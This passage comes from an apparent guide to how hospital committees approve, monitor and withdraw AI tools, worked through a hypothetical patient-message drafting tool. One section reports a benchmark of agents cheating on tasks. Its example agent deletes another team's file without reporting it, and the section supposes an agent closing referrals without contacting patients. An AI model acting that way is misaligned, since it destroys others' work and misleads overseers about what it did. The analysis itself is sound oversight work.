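Checking can help. *For the record*, a review of scribe research, cites a study of notes made with speech recognition, in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. But reviewers may miss more of a language model's mistakes, because they read smoothly, whereas speech recognition errors tend to be obvious nonsense. The same review cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a scribe's draft, which is longer than most doctors have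 for a portal message.

The most direct evidence on drafted messages comes from an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), cited by Fox and colleagues. Physicians reviewed drafted replies containing planted errors and caught only a quarter to a third of them. They caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so people may not share the automatic graders' particular difficulty detecting missing facts.

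At UC Davis, physicians left 14.9 percent of 960 notes written by the scribe unedited. Nobody knows how many of those had serious errors. If serious errors were as common in unedited notes as in the rest, about 60 of the estimated 400 would have gone into the record uncorrected. The number in unedited notes may well be lower, since physicians are more likely to leave a good draft unedited, but they may also have missed errors in the notes they edited.

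Errors that a doctor misses in an AI scribe's note can spread. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that staff copy, summarise and code signed notes, and that other AI tools use them as input. Small errors can therefore build up across a patient's record.

Testing and checking both matter because the number of dangerous messages that reach patients is the number the tool writes multiplied by the share that doctors miss. If 1 percent of Larkmere's 100,000 drafts are dangerous and doctors catch a third of those, about 670 go out each year. A better tool that writes dangerous drafts 0.1 percent of the time would cut that to about 67 if doctors still caught a third. To match that with the weaker tool, doctors would have to catch about 93 percent of the dangerous drafts.

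Larkmere can measure its doctors' catch rate before launch. It could ask 20 doctors to work through 30 drafts each at their normal pace, in a copy of the inbox that cannot send messages. If 5 of each doctor's drafts contain planted errors, the test gives 100 chances to catch a dangerous draft, at no risk to patients. The doctors should know that they are taking part in a test but not which drafts contain errors. They will probably be more alert than on an ordinary evening, so the test is likely to overestimate their usual catch rate.

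The planted errors should include some that a clinician can't catch by checking the record. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a clinician and a model make a safer pair only if they fail on different cases. Suppose a cardiologist has stopped a patient's tablet, but the letter saying so hasn't been scanned. The tool reads the old medication list and drafts a reply telling the patient to keep taking the tablet. A careful doctor who checks the record sees the tablet on the same list and sends the message.

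## Deciding whether to approve, limit or refuse

Suppose Larkmere's reviewers find two serious errors in 300 drafts about medicines, and its doctors catch 41 of the 100 errors planted in the inbox test. At those rates, the tool would write 10,000 drafts about medicines a year, about 67 would contain a serious error, and doctors would send about 39 of those to patients. The committee could refuse the tool, stop it from drafting messages about medicines, or wait until the clinics scan their letters faster, but the test results alone don't determine which it should choose.

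### Five possible decisions

A committee can approve a tool, approve it with conditions, allow a pilot or study, defer the request, or refuse it. Few committees list all five. For the high-risk tools that reach Advocate Health's governance committee, Wells and colleagues give three outcomes:

- proceed to implementation under high-risk conditions;
- proceed to a pilot or research study;
- do not proceed, because the tool would create an intolerable risk for the organisation.

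The conditions in the first outcome include a label that summarises the tool and its review, and training that users repeat regularly. The tool may still need a cybersecurity review and financial approval.

According to Batchelder and Dale, the committee at North Country Hospital in rural Vermont can recommend approval, conditional approval or deferral, each with a written summary, but not refusal. Leaving out refusal may be tactful in a small hospital where everyone knows the person who asked, but it also means the committee can effectively refuse a request by deferring it indefinitely, without having to justify a refusal.

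A deferral is more useful when it tells people what has to happen before the tool is released. The chief information officer (CIO) of Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio said in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25* that the hospital had been slow to deploy connectors for Copilot and ChatGPT until it finished security work on its file shares. A connector lets an assistant search an organisation's files, so it could bring up a patient list that someone saved in the wrong folder years ago.

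North Country approved its AI scribe with a condition. Doctors asked whether the consent patients gave for a human scribe also covered a recording stored on a vendor's servers. The ethics committee recommended telling patients and getting their spoken or written consent. The AI committee decided how much consent was appropriate and made sure patients could opt out.

A pilot makes sense when the hospital expects to learn something that could change its decision. Without a stated question and an end date, a pilot is hard to distinguish from a full release. Mass General Brigham in Boston monitors a tool's performance in real use before extending it to the whole system, according to MedCity News' *How Mass General Brigham Decides Which AI Tools Are Worth Scaling*.

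### What to write down

A usable record of the committee's decision states the permitted and excluded uses, who may use the tool, and the exact version reviewed, including the underlying model. Minutes that read "approved, subject to monitoring" are little help to a nurse who wants to know whether she may use the tool for children's messages. Every condition needs a named person and a date. The record also names the business owner and the person who can switch the tool off.

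When an approval has an expiry date, the committee has to re-examine the assumptions behind it. UCI Health set up its AI governance in 2023 and is already restructuring it. Its chief AI officer, Deepti Pandita, explains in Qventus' *Beyond the Pilot* (2026) that current governance assumes a human in the loop, but future governance may not. A 2023 approval with no expiry date would continue to rest on that assumption without anyone deciding that it should.

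Recording dissent helps later reviewers know where to look, and members who know their objections will be on file have less reason to block the whole decision. Committees may still hesitate to record dissent, because an objection that later proves right looks bad in court.

### Documented refusals and limits

Most of what outsiders know about refusals comes from executives' accounts of their own committees. CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 hospitals, has a 25-member Enterprise Data and Governance Committee drawn from technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance. When CommonSpirit renegotiated its contract for an AI scribe, the vendor could not meet its requirements on the use of patient data, and the committee dropped the vendor. CommonSpirit's CIO, Daniel Barchi, said in *Avoiding Missteps*, an American Hospital Association article, that the committee has also rejected 17 proposed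 uses. CommonSpirit tracks 260 active AI tools. If the committee had approved all of them, its refusal rate would be about 6 percent, though that leaves out requests that people withdrew or never made because they expected a refusal.

The scribe case is instructive because the tool was already in use and the hospital group had leverage at renewal. The objection was to a contract term, which the vendor could accept or reject. A committee that objects to a vague risk of error has a harder case to make.

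Some health systems rule out whole classes of AI use before anyone requests them. Bruce (2026), in *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*, reported in October that technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health in Indiana and elsewhere still had such limits. The limits that other systems have described mostly concern AI that acts on its own. CommonSpirit will always keep a clinician between the patient and any AI tool that would otherwise diagnose or act by itself. Richard Zane, chief medical and innovation officer at UCHealth in Colorado, said that AI may make strong recommendations and prepare orders in advance, but that a clinician must click "accept" (Awesome Capital, *Kill switches, guardrails*, 2026, a blog's repost of a Becker's article).

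Health leaders in a November 2025 survey also considered unsupervised AI risky in high-stakes care, citing data accuracy and patient safety, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*. Carta Healthcare, a vendor, released the survey.

A rule that a clinician must always be present would exclude some tools that hospitals already use. WellSpan Health in Pennsylvania has a phone agent that handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month with no clinician present. WellSpan limits it to safety monitoring and to calls that help patients catch up on missed care, and AHA reports that a human reviews every interaction before the agent gets more autonomy. If each review takes two minutes, reviewing every call would take about 4,700 hours a month, the work of 29 full-time staff. Larkmere could not afford that many reviewers, so it should not set such a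 condition.

### Conditions for connecting ChatGPT to Epic

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that health care organisations could connect ChatGPT to their Epic records. A clinician can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit and get a summary that cites entries in the chart. Three days later, *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) reported that five health system leaders had made their support conditional. They included Craig Kwiatkowski, the CIO of Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, which was one of the seven launch partners.

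OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes several built-in limits that a committee might ask for. The connection is currently read-only, so it can't change a record, place an order or message a patient. Users sign in with their own Epic accounts and see only the charts they could already open. Administrators choose which roles get access, and they have to start in a test environment with synthetic records before connecting real ones. The hospital also needs a business associate agreement, the contract that US privacy law requires before a company handles patient data on its behalf. Clicking past an on-screen warning doesn't extend that agreement to anything it didn't already cover.

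These limits control access and actions, but the committee still has to decide what clinicians may do with the answers. Even if ChatGPT never writes to the record, a clinician can paste a summary into a note when it misses that a drug was stopped. Synthetic records will show whether the connection works, but they are probably tidier than a real chart with fifteen years of scanned letters.

In OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), physicians rated responses across 27 clinical uses, and 99.1 percent of their 4,363 ratings were "safe". In a hospital whose clinicians asked 1,000 questions a day, the same rate would mean nine unsafe answers a day, which could be alarming unless clinicians check the chart. A committee could approve a few of the 27 uses, such as preparing for a visit, and test those on its own patients. The EHR connection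 is read-only for now, so the approval should lapse if OpenAI adds write access.

### Fast tracks and the queue

A committee that gives every request the same review will soon have a long queue. North Country therefore has a fast track for administrative tools that don't involve decision support, diagnosis or other direct decisions about patient care. At Geisinger, AI requests come through the same system as other software requests, and the low-risk half get a review that the chief medical information officer, Benjamin Hohmuth, calls "pretty light touch". Gamble, in *Less “Magic,” More Augmentation*, contrasts this with Jefferson Health, which has ten AI subcommittees covering subjects from imaging to bias. A request there must clear several committees before it goes to the project management office.

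A fast track may still not be enough to stop a backlog from growing. Suppose a health system larger than Larkmere receives 30 requests a month and can complete 12 full reviews. If it sends half of the requests to a fast track, 15 still need a full review, so the backlog grows by 3 a month. The fast track also takes some staff time. The table shows how the backlog changes over a year if a light review takes either no time or a tenth as long as a full one.

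| Arrangement | Change in backlog each month | Backlog after a year | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fast track | +18 | 216 | 18 months |
| Half on a fast track that takes no time | +3 | 36 | 3 months |
| Half on a fast track, a tenth of the time each | +4.5 | 54 | About 5 months |
| 70 percent on a fast track, a tenth of the time each | None | None | Short |

Advocate and Geisinger both found only about half of their tools to be low risk. To fast-track 70 percent, as in the last row, this system would have to give a light review to some tools that score as moderate risk on its own questions. If a full review takes 40 hours, closing the gap in the third row without doing that would take 180 more staff hours a month, slightly more than one full-time reviewer.

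Without that reviewer, the committee's standards fall, usually without anyone deciding to lower them. Reviewers read 50 drafts instead of 300. Borderline tools end up in a lower tier or are approved on conditions that nobody has time to check. Requests backed by an impatient executive move to the front of the queue. Intermountain Health in Utah aims to decide whether to proceed with an idea within 30 days, a good discipline for teams with enough staff. A committee with a three-month queue could meet that deadline only by cutting its reviews short.

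It is better to choose openly what to cut. The committee could review one scribe when five departments have each asked for their own, or turn away requests without evidence. It could also publish its waiting times, so that executives who want faster decisions can see what they would have to fund.

### Pressure to approve

Leaders have often promised results before a committee sees the tool. Gamble reports that Jefferson's executives set a target of saving clinicians 10 million hours over three years, so a committee member there who votes against a time-saving tool is also opposing that target. *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren’t sold* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that chief medical, nursing and medical information officers at large systems said investment was outpacing strategic discipline.

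A contract can also narrow the choice. Penn State Health bought Epic's full AI package with its new record system and then began sorting the tools into those it wanted at launch and those it would hold back (Becker's Hospital Review, *Why Penn State Health is adopting Epic’s entire AI suite*). Once a hospital has paid for the whole package, refusing one feature may save no money, but the hospital can still delay features. Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, held off on 50 Epic AI features and planned to introduce them gradually under clinical oversight (Diaz, 2026, *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*). Inspira Health in New Jersey, by contrast, launched its new Epic system with 50 AI tools.

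Inspira also expects to turn off around 100 applications from other companies, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Inspira launches Epic EHR with 50 AI suite tools*. The incumbent vendor's advantage is partly earned, because its tool needs no new login and often no new data contract. Kwiatkowski said in Healthcare IT News' *Cedars-Sinai CIO's tips to ensure genAI is fair, appropriate, valid, effective* that Cedars-Sinai prefers to use its existing platforms where they support the workflow. The vendor can also make it harder for rivals to compete. James Wellman, CIO of a rural hospital in New York State, said in a piece reposted by Awesome Capital (2026) that record vendors hesitate to let some competitors into their market. A committee can offset some of the incumbent's advantage by asking it to pass the same test as a newcomer.

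Competition between hospitals adds to the pressure to adopt AI. At a webinar sponsored by an AI scribe vendor, Northwell Health's chief digital officer, Kristin Myers, said its finance chief believes the system must have AI scribes to stay competitive. In a survey of more than 60 technology leaders, 94 percent said that delaying the use of AI would put their organisation at a competitive disadvantage, according to Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *New CIO Report* (2026). However, only 4 percent of health systems had scaled AI with measurable outcomes, so few hospitals can have fallen far behind a rival yet.

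### Whether committees hold back useful tools

The people Wells and colleagues interviewed worried that a bureaucratic review would leave their health system behind the market. Barchi goes further and argues that hospitals live with many risks and should not treat AI as uniquely dangerous. His example is CommonSpirit's dashboard, which shows the figures for its AI tools next to the number of people who died in North American hospital car parks and garages last year, 120. The comparison is a fair warning against demanding zero risk, but it doesn't show how many people a given AI tool would hurt.

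Barchi's better evidence is a tool that CommonSpirit's Arizona emergency departments use to find signs of human trafficking in patients' records. He said he wished it could spread faster. If it works as he describes, some victims go unnoticed each month that another hospital delays adopting it.

Delay can also lead staff to use unapproved tools. When OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians in April 2026, Gartner's *ChatGPT for Clinicians Forces Urgent AI Enablement* (2026) urged CIOs to evaluate clinical assistants quickly or risk medical staff bypassing IT governance entirely. Parkview released 18 Epic features to all providers at once in October 2025, and its monthly AI use rose about fiftyfold by January, Becker's Hospital Review reports. That increase shows there was demand for the features, but not how many of their outputs were right.

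Adopting tools too quickly also causes problems. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, describes leaders dropping tools that patients ignored or that Epic made redundant, including a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and fall-detection cameras at Renown. Reid Health's CIO, Muhammad Siddiqui, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI regrets?* that his organisation had pursued interesting ideas before defining the problem. These accounts are one-sided, because a CIO has invoices for the tools that failed but no record of what a refused tool would have done. A committee could correct for this by reviewing its refusals a year later and asking a hospital that bought the same tool how it performed.

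Committees are only one cause of delay. Google Cloud's Aashima Gupta says unpredictable costs and technical complexity make it difficult to move AI projects past the pilot stage (Hughes, 2026, *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage*).

Delay does much more harm with some tools than with others, so a single judgement about it is of little use. On the earlier estimate, Larkmere's drafting tool would save its doctors about 111 hours a year, or 28 hours over a three-month wait. If the tool were launched without restrictions, patients would receive about ten replies with serious errors in those three months, so the wait is plainly worth it. A well-tested tool that finds trafficking victims, however, should be reviewed first.

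### Larkmere's decision

Larkmere's committee chooses a pilot that excludes messages about medicines, where the test found the serious errors. The vendor can filter messages by subject, but in a trial the filter let through 9 of 300 messages about medicines.

| Item | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Decision | Six-month pilot; no use outside the four named clinics |
| Question for the pilot | Do clinicians save time after checking, and do medicine messages get past the filter? |
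| Permitted use | Drafts of replies to non-urgent messages from adults; a clinician reads and sends each one |
| Excluded | Medicines, pregnancy, hospice care, consent, capacity to decide, and any automatic sending |
| Users | The 24 doctors and nurses at the four clinics who have completed the training |
| Version | The vendor's release number, its standing instructions and the underlying model, as tested; any change suspends the pilot until a retest |
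| Conditions | A named pharmacist checks 50 sent replies a month, in 2.5 paid hours; the records manager reports each month how long letters take to reach the medication list |
| Business owner | Director of primary care |
| Who can switch it off | The on-call medical leader, through the EHR analyst on duty |
| Expiry | 31 July 2027; the button disappears unless the committee renews |
| Vote | Six in favour, one against |
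| Dissent | The nurse member: patients often describe a side effect without naming a drug, and the filter trial used only messages that reviewers had recognised as being about medicines |

The four clinics would receive about 500 medicine messages in six months, and the filter would miss 15 of them at the trial's rate. At two serious errors per 300 drafts, the chance that any of those 15 drafts contains a serious error is about one in ten. The nurse objects that the number of missed messages could be much higher, since nobody has counted messages such as "my ankles have been swollen since Tuesday". The committee can't rule this out, so it asks the pharmacist to look for such messages among the 50 replies and to report the first one immediately.

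## Monitoring, updates and withdrawal after approval

Larkmere's pilot starts with one model, one set of standing instructions and 24 newly trained users. All of that could change within three months. The vendor may move to a newer model because the developer is retiring the old one. An engineer may add an instruction that makes the drafts friendlier and, as a side effect, too reassuring about symptoms. A nurse may find that the tool writes decent referral letters if she types her request as though a patient had sent it. A doctor who has sent 200 good drafts will probably read the next one faster than the first.

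Hospitals seem less prepared to oversee AI tools after approval than to approve them. At the July 2026 meeting that Digital Health Insights covered, health system leaders could describe their intake procedures in detail but had little to say about who checks a tool eighteen months after launch. AI scribes were a partial exception. One leader's radiology triage tools had brought permanent training and compliance costs, none of which were in the business case.

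### FAIR-AI's Safe AI Plan

At Advocate Health, the data science team and the business owner write a Safe AI Plan together for every tool that goes live. Wells and colleagues require the business owner to attest to five things at regular intervals. The second column lists evidence that Larkmere's director of primary care could attach.

| The business owner attests that | Evidence from Larkmere's pilot |
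|---|---|
| The tool's use still matches the approved use | A sample of drafts from each clinic, read for unapproved uses such as referral letters |
| The underlying data and workflows have not substantially changed | The records manager's figures on how long letters take to reach the medication list |
| The tool delivers the expected benefit | Minutes per reply, including checking, compared with the months before the pilot |
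| No unforeseen risks have appeared | Incident reports, complaints and the pharmacist's findings |
| New regulations raise no concerns | A note from the compliance officer |

If the original review found specific risks, the owner also has to explain how the hospital evaluates each one, with a metric where possible. For a generative tool, that metric can be periodic user feedback on accuracy. The plan also covers transparency, and the owner has to add an alert, a disclaimer or a consent step where users might not realise that they are dealing with AI.

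The plan takes little enough work to apply to every tool, but the person who asked for the tool also certifies it. Without attached evidence, an attestation shows only that someone signed it. None of the five statements explicitly covers a new underlying model, so Larkmere should add a sixth that gives the current model version and the date of its last test.

User feedback is also a weak measure of accuracy, because doctors can't report errors they don't notice. In Larkmere's inbox test, doctors caught 41 percent of errors. At that rate, the committee would hear about fewer than half of the errors even if doctors reported every one they caught.

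### What to measure when the output is text

The four pilot clinics send about 750 replies a month that started as drafts, and the pharmacist monitors them by reading 50.

If one reply in 200 has a serious error, a sample of 50 has a 22 percent chance of including at least one. If the error rate then quadruples to one in 50, the chance rises to 64 percent, so the pharmacist would still find no serious errors in more than a third of months. A sample this small will reveal a gross fault, such as a new version that gives every patient the wrong clinic's phone number. To detect a moderate decline, the committee has to pool several months of samples or pay for more replies to be read.

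The pharmacist should read the model's original draft as well as the reply that was sent. If the drafts get worse but doctors correct them, the sent replies will look fine until a busy week, when doctors have less time to make corrections. Other measures take less work because the software collects them, but most are ambiguous.

| Measure | What a rise could mean | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
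| Serious errors in sampled drafts | The tool has got worse, or the sample was unlucky | The dates of version changes |
| Serious errors in sampled sent replies | Doctors are missing more, or the drafts contain more | Errors in the original drafts |
| Share of drafts sent unedited | The drafts are better, or doctors check less | How long each draft stays open |
| Share of drafts discarded | The drafts are worse, or patients are asking harder questions | The subjects of the discarded drafts |
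| "Thumbs down" clicks | A new fault, or more people using the button | The number of active users |
| Complaints and repeat messages | Patients find the replies unclear or wrong | The same clinics before the pilot |

The share of unedited drafts is the easiest measure to misread. Suppose it rises from 15 to 40 percent while the median time a draft stays open falls from 25 seconds to 6. The shorter time suggests that doctors have stopped reading the drafts, though the vendor could present the higher share as proof of quality. Larkmere could find out which explanation is right by repeating its inbox test with newly planted errors every six months.

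Measuring results by patient group requires a separate sample, because the pharmacist's 50 replies will include only about two answers to Spanish messages. Once a quarter, a Spanish-speaking clinician could read 100 such answers, drawn from several clinics if necessary.

In a paper for the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, Joyce and colleagues suggest matching the monitoring effort to the tool's risk. Low-risk tools may need only a feedback button and an occasional review, while higher-risk tools warrant closer oversight. Joyce and colleagues also list using AI to check other AI as an option. An automatic grader could read all 750 replies, though it would probably miss most omissions.

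### When an update needs a notice, a retest or a full review

A committee should treat a new underlying model as a new release, since the existing test results are for the old one. Hyperscribe's median score rose by more than ten points when its vendor switched to newer models. But a median score can rise even when the new model makes new kinds of errors that doctors haven't learned to expect.

Joyce and colleagues want hospitals to require vendors to highlight any version change that may affect patient safety, and note that changes to a tool may call for another review. They leave it to each hospital to decide which changes do. Larkmere could ask two questions about each update:

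- Could it change what the model writes?
- Could it change what happens after a mistake, for instance by adding patients, users or actions, or by making checking less likely?

If both answers are "no", a notice is enough. If only the first is "yes", Larkmere retests the tool. If the second is "yes", the tool goes back to the committee for a full review.

| Update to the drafting tool | Response |
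|---|---|
| The vendor rewrites the help page | Notice |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model | Retest on the full set of messages |
| The vendor adds a line to the standing instructions | Retest, mainly on messages the new line could affect |
| The model starts to receive scanned letters | Retest, including patients whose old letters contradict newer ones |
| Doctors can send a draft without scrolling through it | Full review, because checking becomes less likely |
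| The tool covers messages about medicines | Full review |
| The tool can book appointments | Full review |
| A new subcontractor stores the drafts | Privacy and security review before the change |
| A retest exceeds the committee's limit for serious errors | Full review, with the tool off in the meantime |

For a retest, Larkmere runs the new version on messages it has already used and adds some recent ones, in case the vendor has tuned the product to the old set. Reading 300 drafts takes about 15 hours. If the old version made two serious errors and the new one makes six, chance could easily explain the difference. Reviewers should look at what the six errors have in common. If all six involve a failure to account for a recent hospital stay, the committee has found a fault it can describe to the vendor, even if the increase in errors is not statistically significant.

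The contract determines how much notice Larkmere gets of an update. With thirty days' notice, it can finish the retest before doctors see the new version. If the notice arrives with the update, it is safer to hide the button until the retest is done, as the pilot's conditions require. Hiding a drafting tool causes little disruption, but hiding an AI scribe would disrupt every consultation. A hospital might therefore give the new version of a scribe to a few experienced users first and keep the old one for everyone else, if the vendor allows it. Urgent security fixes can reasonably go live before a retest, provided that someone tests the tool in the following days.

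Some changes come without notice. The vendor could stamp each draft with the model's version number, which would also help in later investigations. Larkmere could run the same 20 messages several times a week and look for sudden changes in length or content. Because a language model's wording varies anyway, a difference would only be a reason to ask the vendor whether the model has changed. Users also need to be told about updates, because a doctor who has learned where the old version goes wrong may look for the new version's mistakes in the wrong places.

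### How much can change when a vendor swaps models

Public tests give a rough idea of how differently two models can behave. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, meaning that they take a shortcut that appears to complete the task but defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

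The test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The lowest rate was 0.8 percent, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal reports that the highest was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Models from a single developer also differ widely:

| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
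| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A vendor could therefore move from 8.0 to 62.8 percent without changing its supplier. If Larkmere used an agent to reduce the number of overdue referrals, the agent might cheat by closing referrals without contacting the patients, and the monthly figures would look excellent.

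These rates do not predict how often an agent would cheat in a hospital. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data, which means Larkmere can't check how closely they resemble its own tasks. The test doesn't measure whether a clinical summary is accurate or leaves out a drug. In a hospital product, the agent works with the vendor's instructions and limits on what it may do, and a person usually checks its work. Any of these could raise or lower the rate.

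The averages are also uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. An average of 8 percent could mean occasional cheating in all 25 scenarios, or cheating in every run of two scenarios and none in the other 23. The ranking also changes with the hazard being tested. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take over an agent. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

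The tracker is little more than a reason to retest Larkmere's drafts after a model swap. If the hospital were using an agent, it could also use the tracker to design a specific test. It could set up a copy of the referral queue in which closing a case is easier than resolving it, and check whether the new model closes cases without resolving them.

### Who reports an AI error

Suppose a patient writes in the pilot's fourth month, "My ankles have been swollen since Tuesday." The message names no drug, so the filter lets it through, as the committee's nurse had warned it would. The tool drafts a friendly reply that suggests raising the legs and waiting a week. The doctor sends it after five seconds. Three days later the patient arrives at an emergency department with heart failure.

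The emergency doctor sees a sick patient and, at most, a portal message signed by a colleague. Neither shows any sign of AI, so any report would probably describe a doctor's mistake. Joyce and colleagues warn of this kind of misattribution. Patients and relatives are often the first to notice harm, but most clinical AI is invisible to them. Clinicians may not know that a tool contributed, and a fault that recurs consistently may not look like an incident.

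The Duke-Margolis paper draws on a workshop in September 2025 with health systems, developers and regulators, and on separate conversations. It finds no widely adopted practices for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI. Many health systems lack the expertise and information to anticipate the risks, and it is often unclear who is accountable for each tool. Joyce and colleagues recommend recording near misses as well as harm, because near misses are more common and can expose a weakness before anyone gets hurt.

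Duke Health, for example, added an AI flag to its existing safety reporting system. When a report carries the flag, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the normal investigation, along with the tool's clinical and technical owners. The reviewer records the severity, the root cause and the steps taken, even if nobody was harmed. A separate register holds other concerns, such as unfairness or a poor fit with the workflow, and dashboards track both the flagged reports and these concerns by tool and location.

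This saves staff from learning a second reporting system. One of the paper's three authors works in Duke Health's AI governance programme, and the paper does not report how many incidents the flag has helped to find. The flag also depends on somebody suspecting that AI was involved. Larkmere's software could instead add the flag whenever a safety report concerns a patient who received an AI-drafted reply in the previous fourteen days. Most of these flags would be irrelevant, but a reviewer could dismiss them quickly.

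### Telling an AI error from a user error

Investigators need to know what the model received, what it wrote, what the doctor saw and what the doctor sent. If the draft was right and the doctor introduced the mistake, the cause was user error. If the record was wrong, the cause was probably the hospital's data, although a good draft might have asked the patient a question. If the record held the relevant fact but the vendor's software never passed it to the model, the fault was in the product around the model.

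In the ankle case, the draft was unsafe and the doctor sent it unread, so blaming only the tool or only the doctor would leave the other problem in place. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) reject the choice between the two as false. They propose "tool-in-loop attribution", in which reviewers follow the case from the patient's situation and the model's input to the user's action and the hospital's response, and note where risk entered or spread. The review assigns no personal blame, but someone must be responsible for each correction.

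The proposal adapts the morbidity and mortality conference, a meeting where surgeons discuss cases that went badly so they can prevent similar ones. A review starts when someone detects an error or near miss. Staff then fill in a standard form and preserve the evidence, a group from several professions discusses the case, and a named person follows up on the corrections. Clinicians report the clinical facts and what a safe output would have been, while investigators look for logs and version numbers. If the logs are missing, the group still reviews the case and treats their absence as a problem to fix.

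Reviewers classify each case under four headings. The methotrexate case in the table comes from the proposal. Patients who take this drug for arthritis normally take it once a week, and daily doses can kill.

| Element | Methotrexate refill | Larkmere's swollen ankles |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: the condition that exposed the weakness | The medication history was incomplete, and the patient reported daily dosing from a pill bottle | A patient described a symptom without naming a drug |
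| Mechanism: how the tool or workflow produced the risk | The model deferred to the wrong outside source and missed a well-known hazard | The filter passed the message, the model gave reassurance without asking about breathlessness, and the doctor did not read the draft |
| Clinical pathway: the effect on care | A recommendation that could cause severe harm if a clinician accepted it | A delay in assessing heart failure |
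| Corrective action: the remedy | A fixed rule that checks how often the patient takes the drug, and pharmacist review of high-risk refills | A nurse reads all messages about new symptoms, and the tool drafts no reply to them |

Separating the trigger from the mechanism stops a hospital from fixing only the case at hand. Larkmere could add "ankle" to the filter's word list, but that would not help the next patient, who writes about a cough.

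There is still little evidence for the scheme. Two reviewers classified five illustrative cases, all about medicines, and agreed on all 20 classifications. Both helped write the proposal, so other reviewers may agree less often. Mui and colleagues call for tests across several institutions.

A hospital probably can't give every near miss a full meeting. Larkmere could reserve full meetings for serious harm and recurring faults, and review the other reports as a batch once a quarter. It should also ask its lawyers whether the state's peer review law protects these case reviews. Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to consider liability protections so that hospitals can share such cases with each other.

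### Switching a tool off

Joyce and colleagues recommend setting safety thresholds before launch, each with a planned response. After the ankle case, Larkmere's on-call medical leader has the EHR analyst on duty stop all drafts at the four clinics that same evening. A single serious error that reaches a patient is enough to trigger a pause, because pausing causes little disruption. With an AI scribe, a hospital might first suspend one version or stop its use in one specialty.

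Hiding the button may leave unsent drafts in doctors' inboxes, so the analyst has to delete them. Withdrawing an agent takes more care, because it may have left a task half finished and may hold passwords or permissions that work outside its own screen. Staff have to revoke its access and then go through its unfinished work by hand. The analyst also saves the logs before the vendor's normal deletion date. If other patients may have received similar replies, someone has to find and contact them. At Larkmere that means searching four months of messages about all symptoms, including those that don't mention ankles.

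Larkmere's doctors can go back to typing their replies. But a clinic that booked more patients per session after an AI scribe made notes faster will need shorter patient lists or extra typing time as soon as the scribe is switched off. A hospital can test its fallback by scheduling an afternoon without the tool.

Before Larkmere's drafts return, the committee should see the results of the investigation and of a retest with messages about symptoms, including some that don't name a drug.

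### Why tools are seldom retired

Hospitals rarely report that their own monitoring led them to withdraw a tool permanently. The CIOs who regretted purchases mostly gave other reasons, such as overlap with Epic. UW Health's subcommittees kept meeting after launch, which may have made its two retirements easier to decide.

Elsewhere, a tool stays in use by default. Withdrawing it takes a decision and evidence, and disappoints the people who like it. Often nobody measured how long the work took before launch, so nobody can show that the tool saves no time. The money and time it takes are also spread out, since the licence may come with the EHR and doctors do the checking in their evenings. The business owner may have moved to another job, which is why Joyce and colleagues advise reassigning responsibility when staff change roles.

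Staff can also lose the skills they need to work without the tool. At the July meeting, one panellist predicted that the industry would regret handing too much thinking to AI more than the mistakes AI made.

Maintenance costs are another reason to retire weak tools. Digital Health Insights reports that UCLA Health had fewer than 300 IT staff before it switched to Epic in 2013 and has since grown to more than 1,000. UCLA Health's chief innovation officer noted that payments for care have not risen to match. AI accounts for only part of the growth in staff, but each new tool requires additional training and monitoring for as long as it is in use.

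With an expiry date, the tool is withdrawn unless somebody makes the case for keeping it. On Larkmere's earlier estimate, drafting replies in all forty clinics would save doctors about 111 hours a year. The pharmacist's checks would take 30 hours a year, even if the pharmacist read no more than in the pilot, and three retests would take another 45. That leaves 36 hours a year, less than one hour per clinic. Unless the pilot shows a much larger saving, the committee should let the tool expire on 31 July.

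## Committees in companies, banks and government agencies

Banks, government agencies and other companies can buy much the same drafting tool as Larkmere, perhaps built on the same model. Their reviewers also register requests, sort them by risk, test tools and decide whether to release them. They differ from a hospital's reviewers in the harm they fear, the authority they have, the evidence they ask for and the rules they work under.

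### The harms feared

| Institution | What the tool might draft | What a wrong draft could do |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | An answer about repaying a mortgage early | The customer pays a fee she didn't owe, and the bank may break consumer law each time it repeats the mistake |
| Benefits agency | A letter explaining why payments have stopped | Someone loses income and misses the deadline to appeal |
| Software company | Installation steps for a customer | The steps fit a different version and bring down the customer's system |

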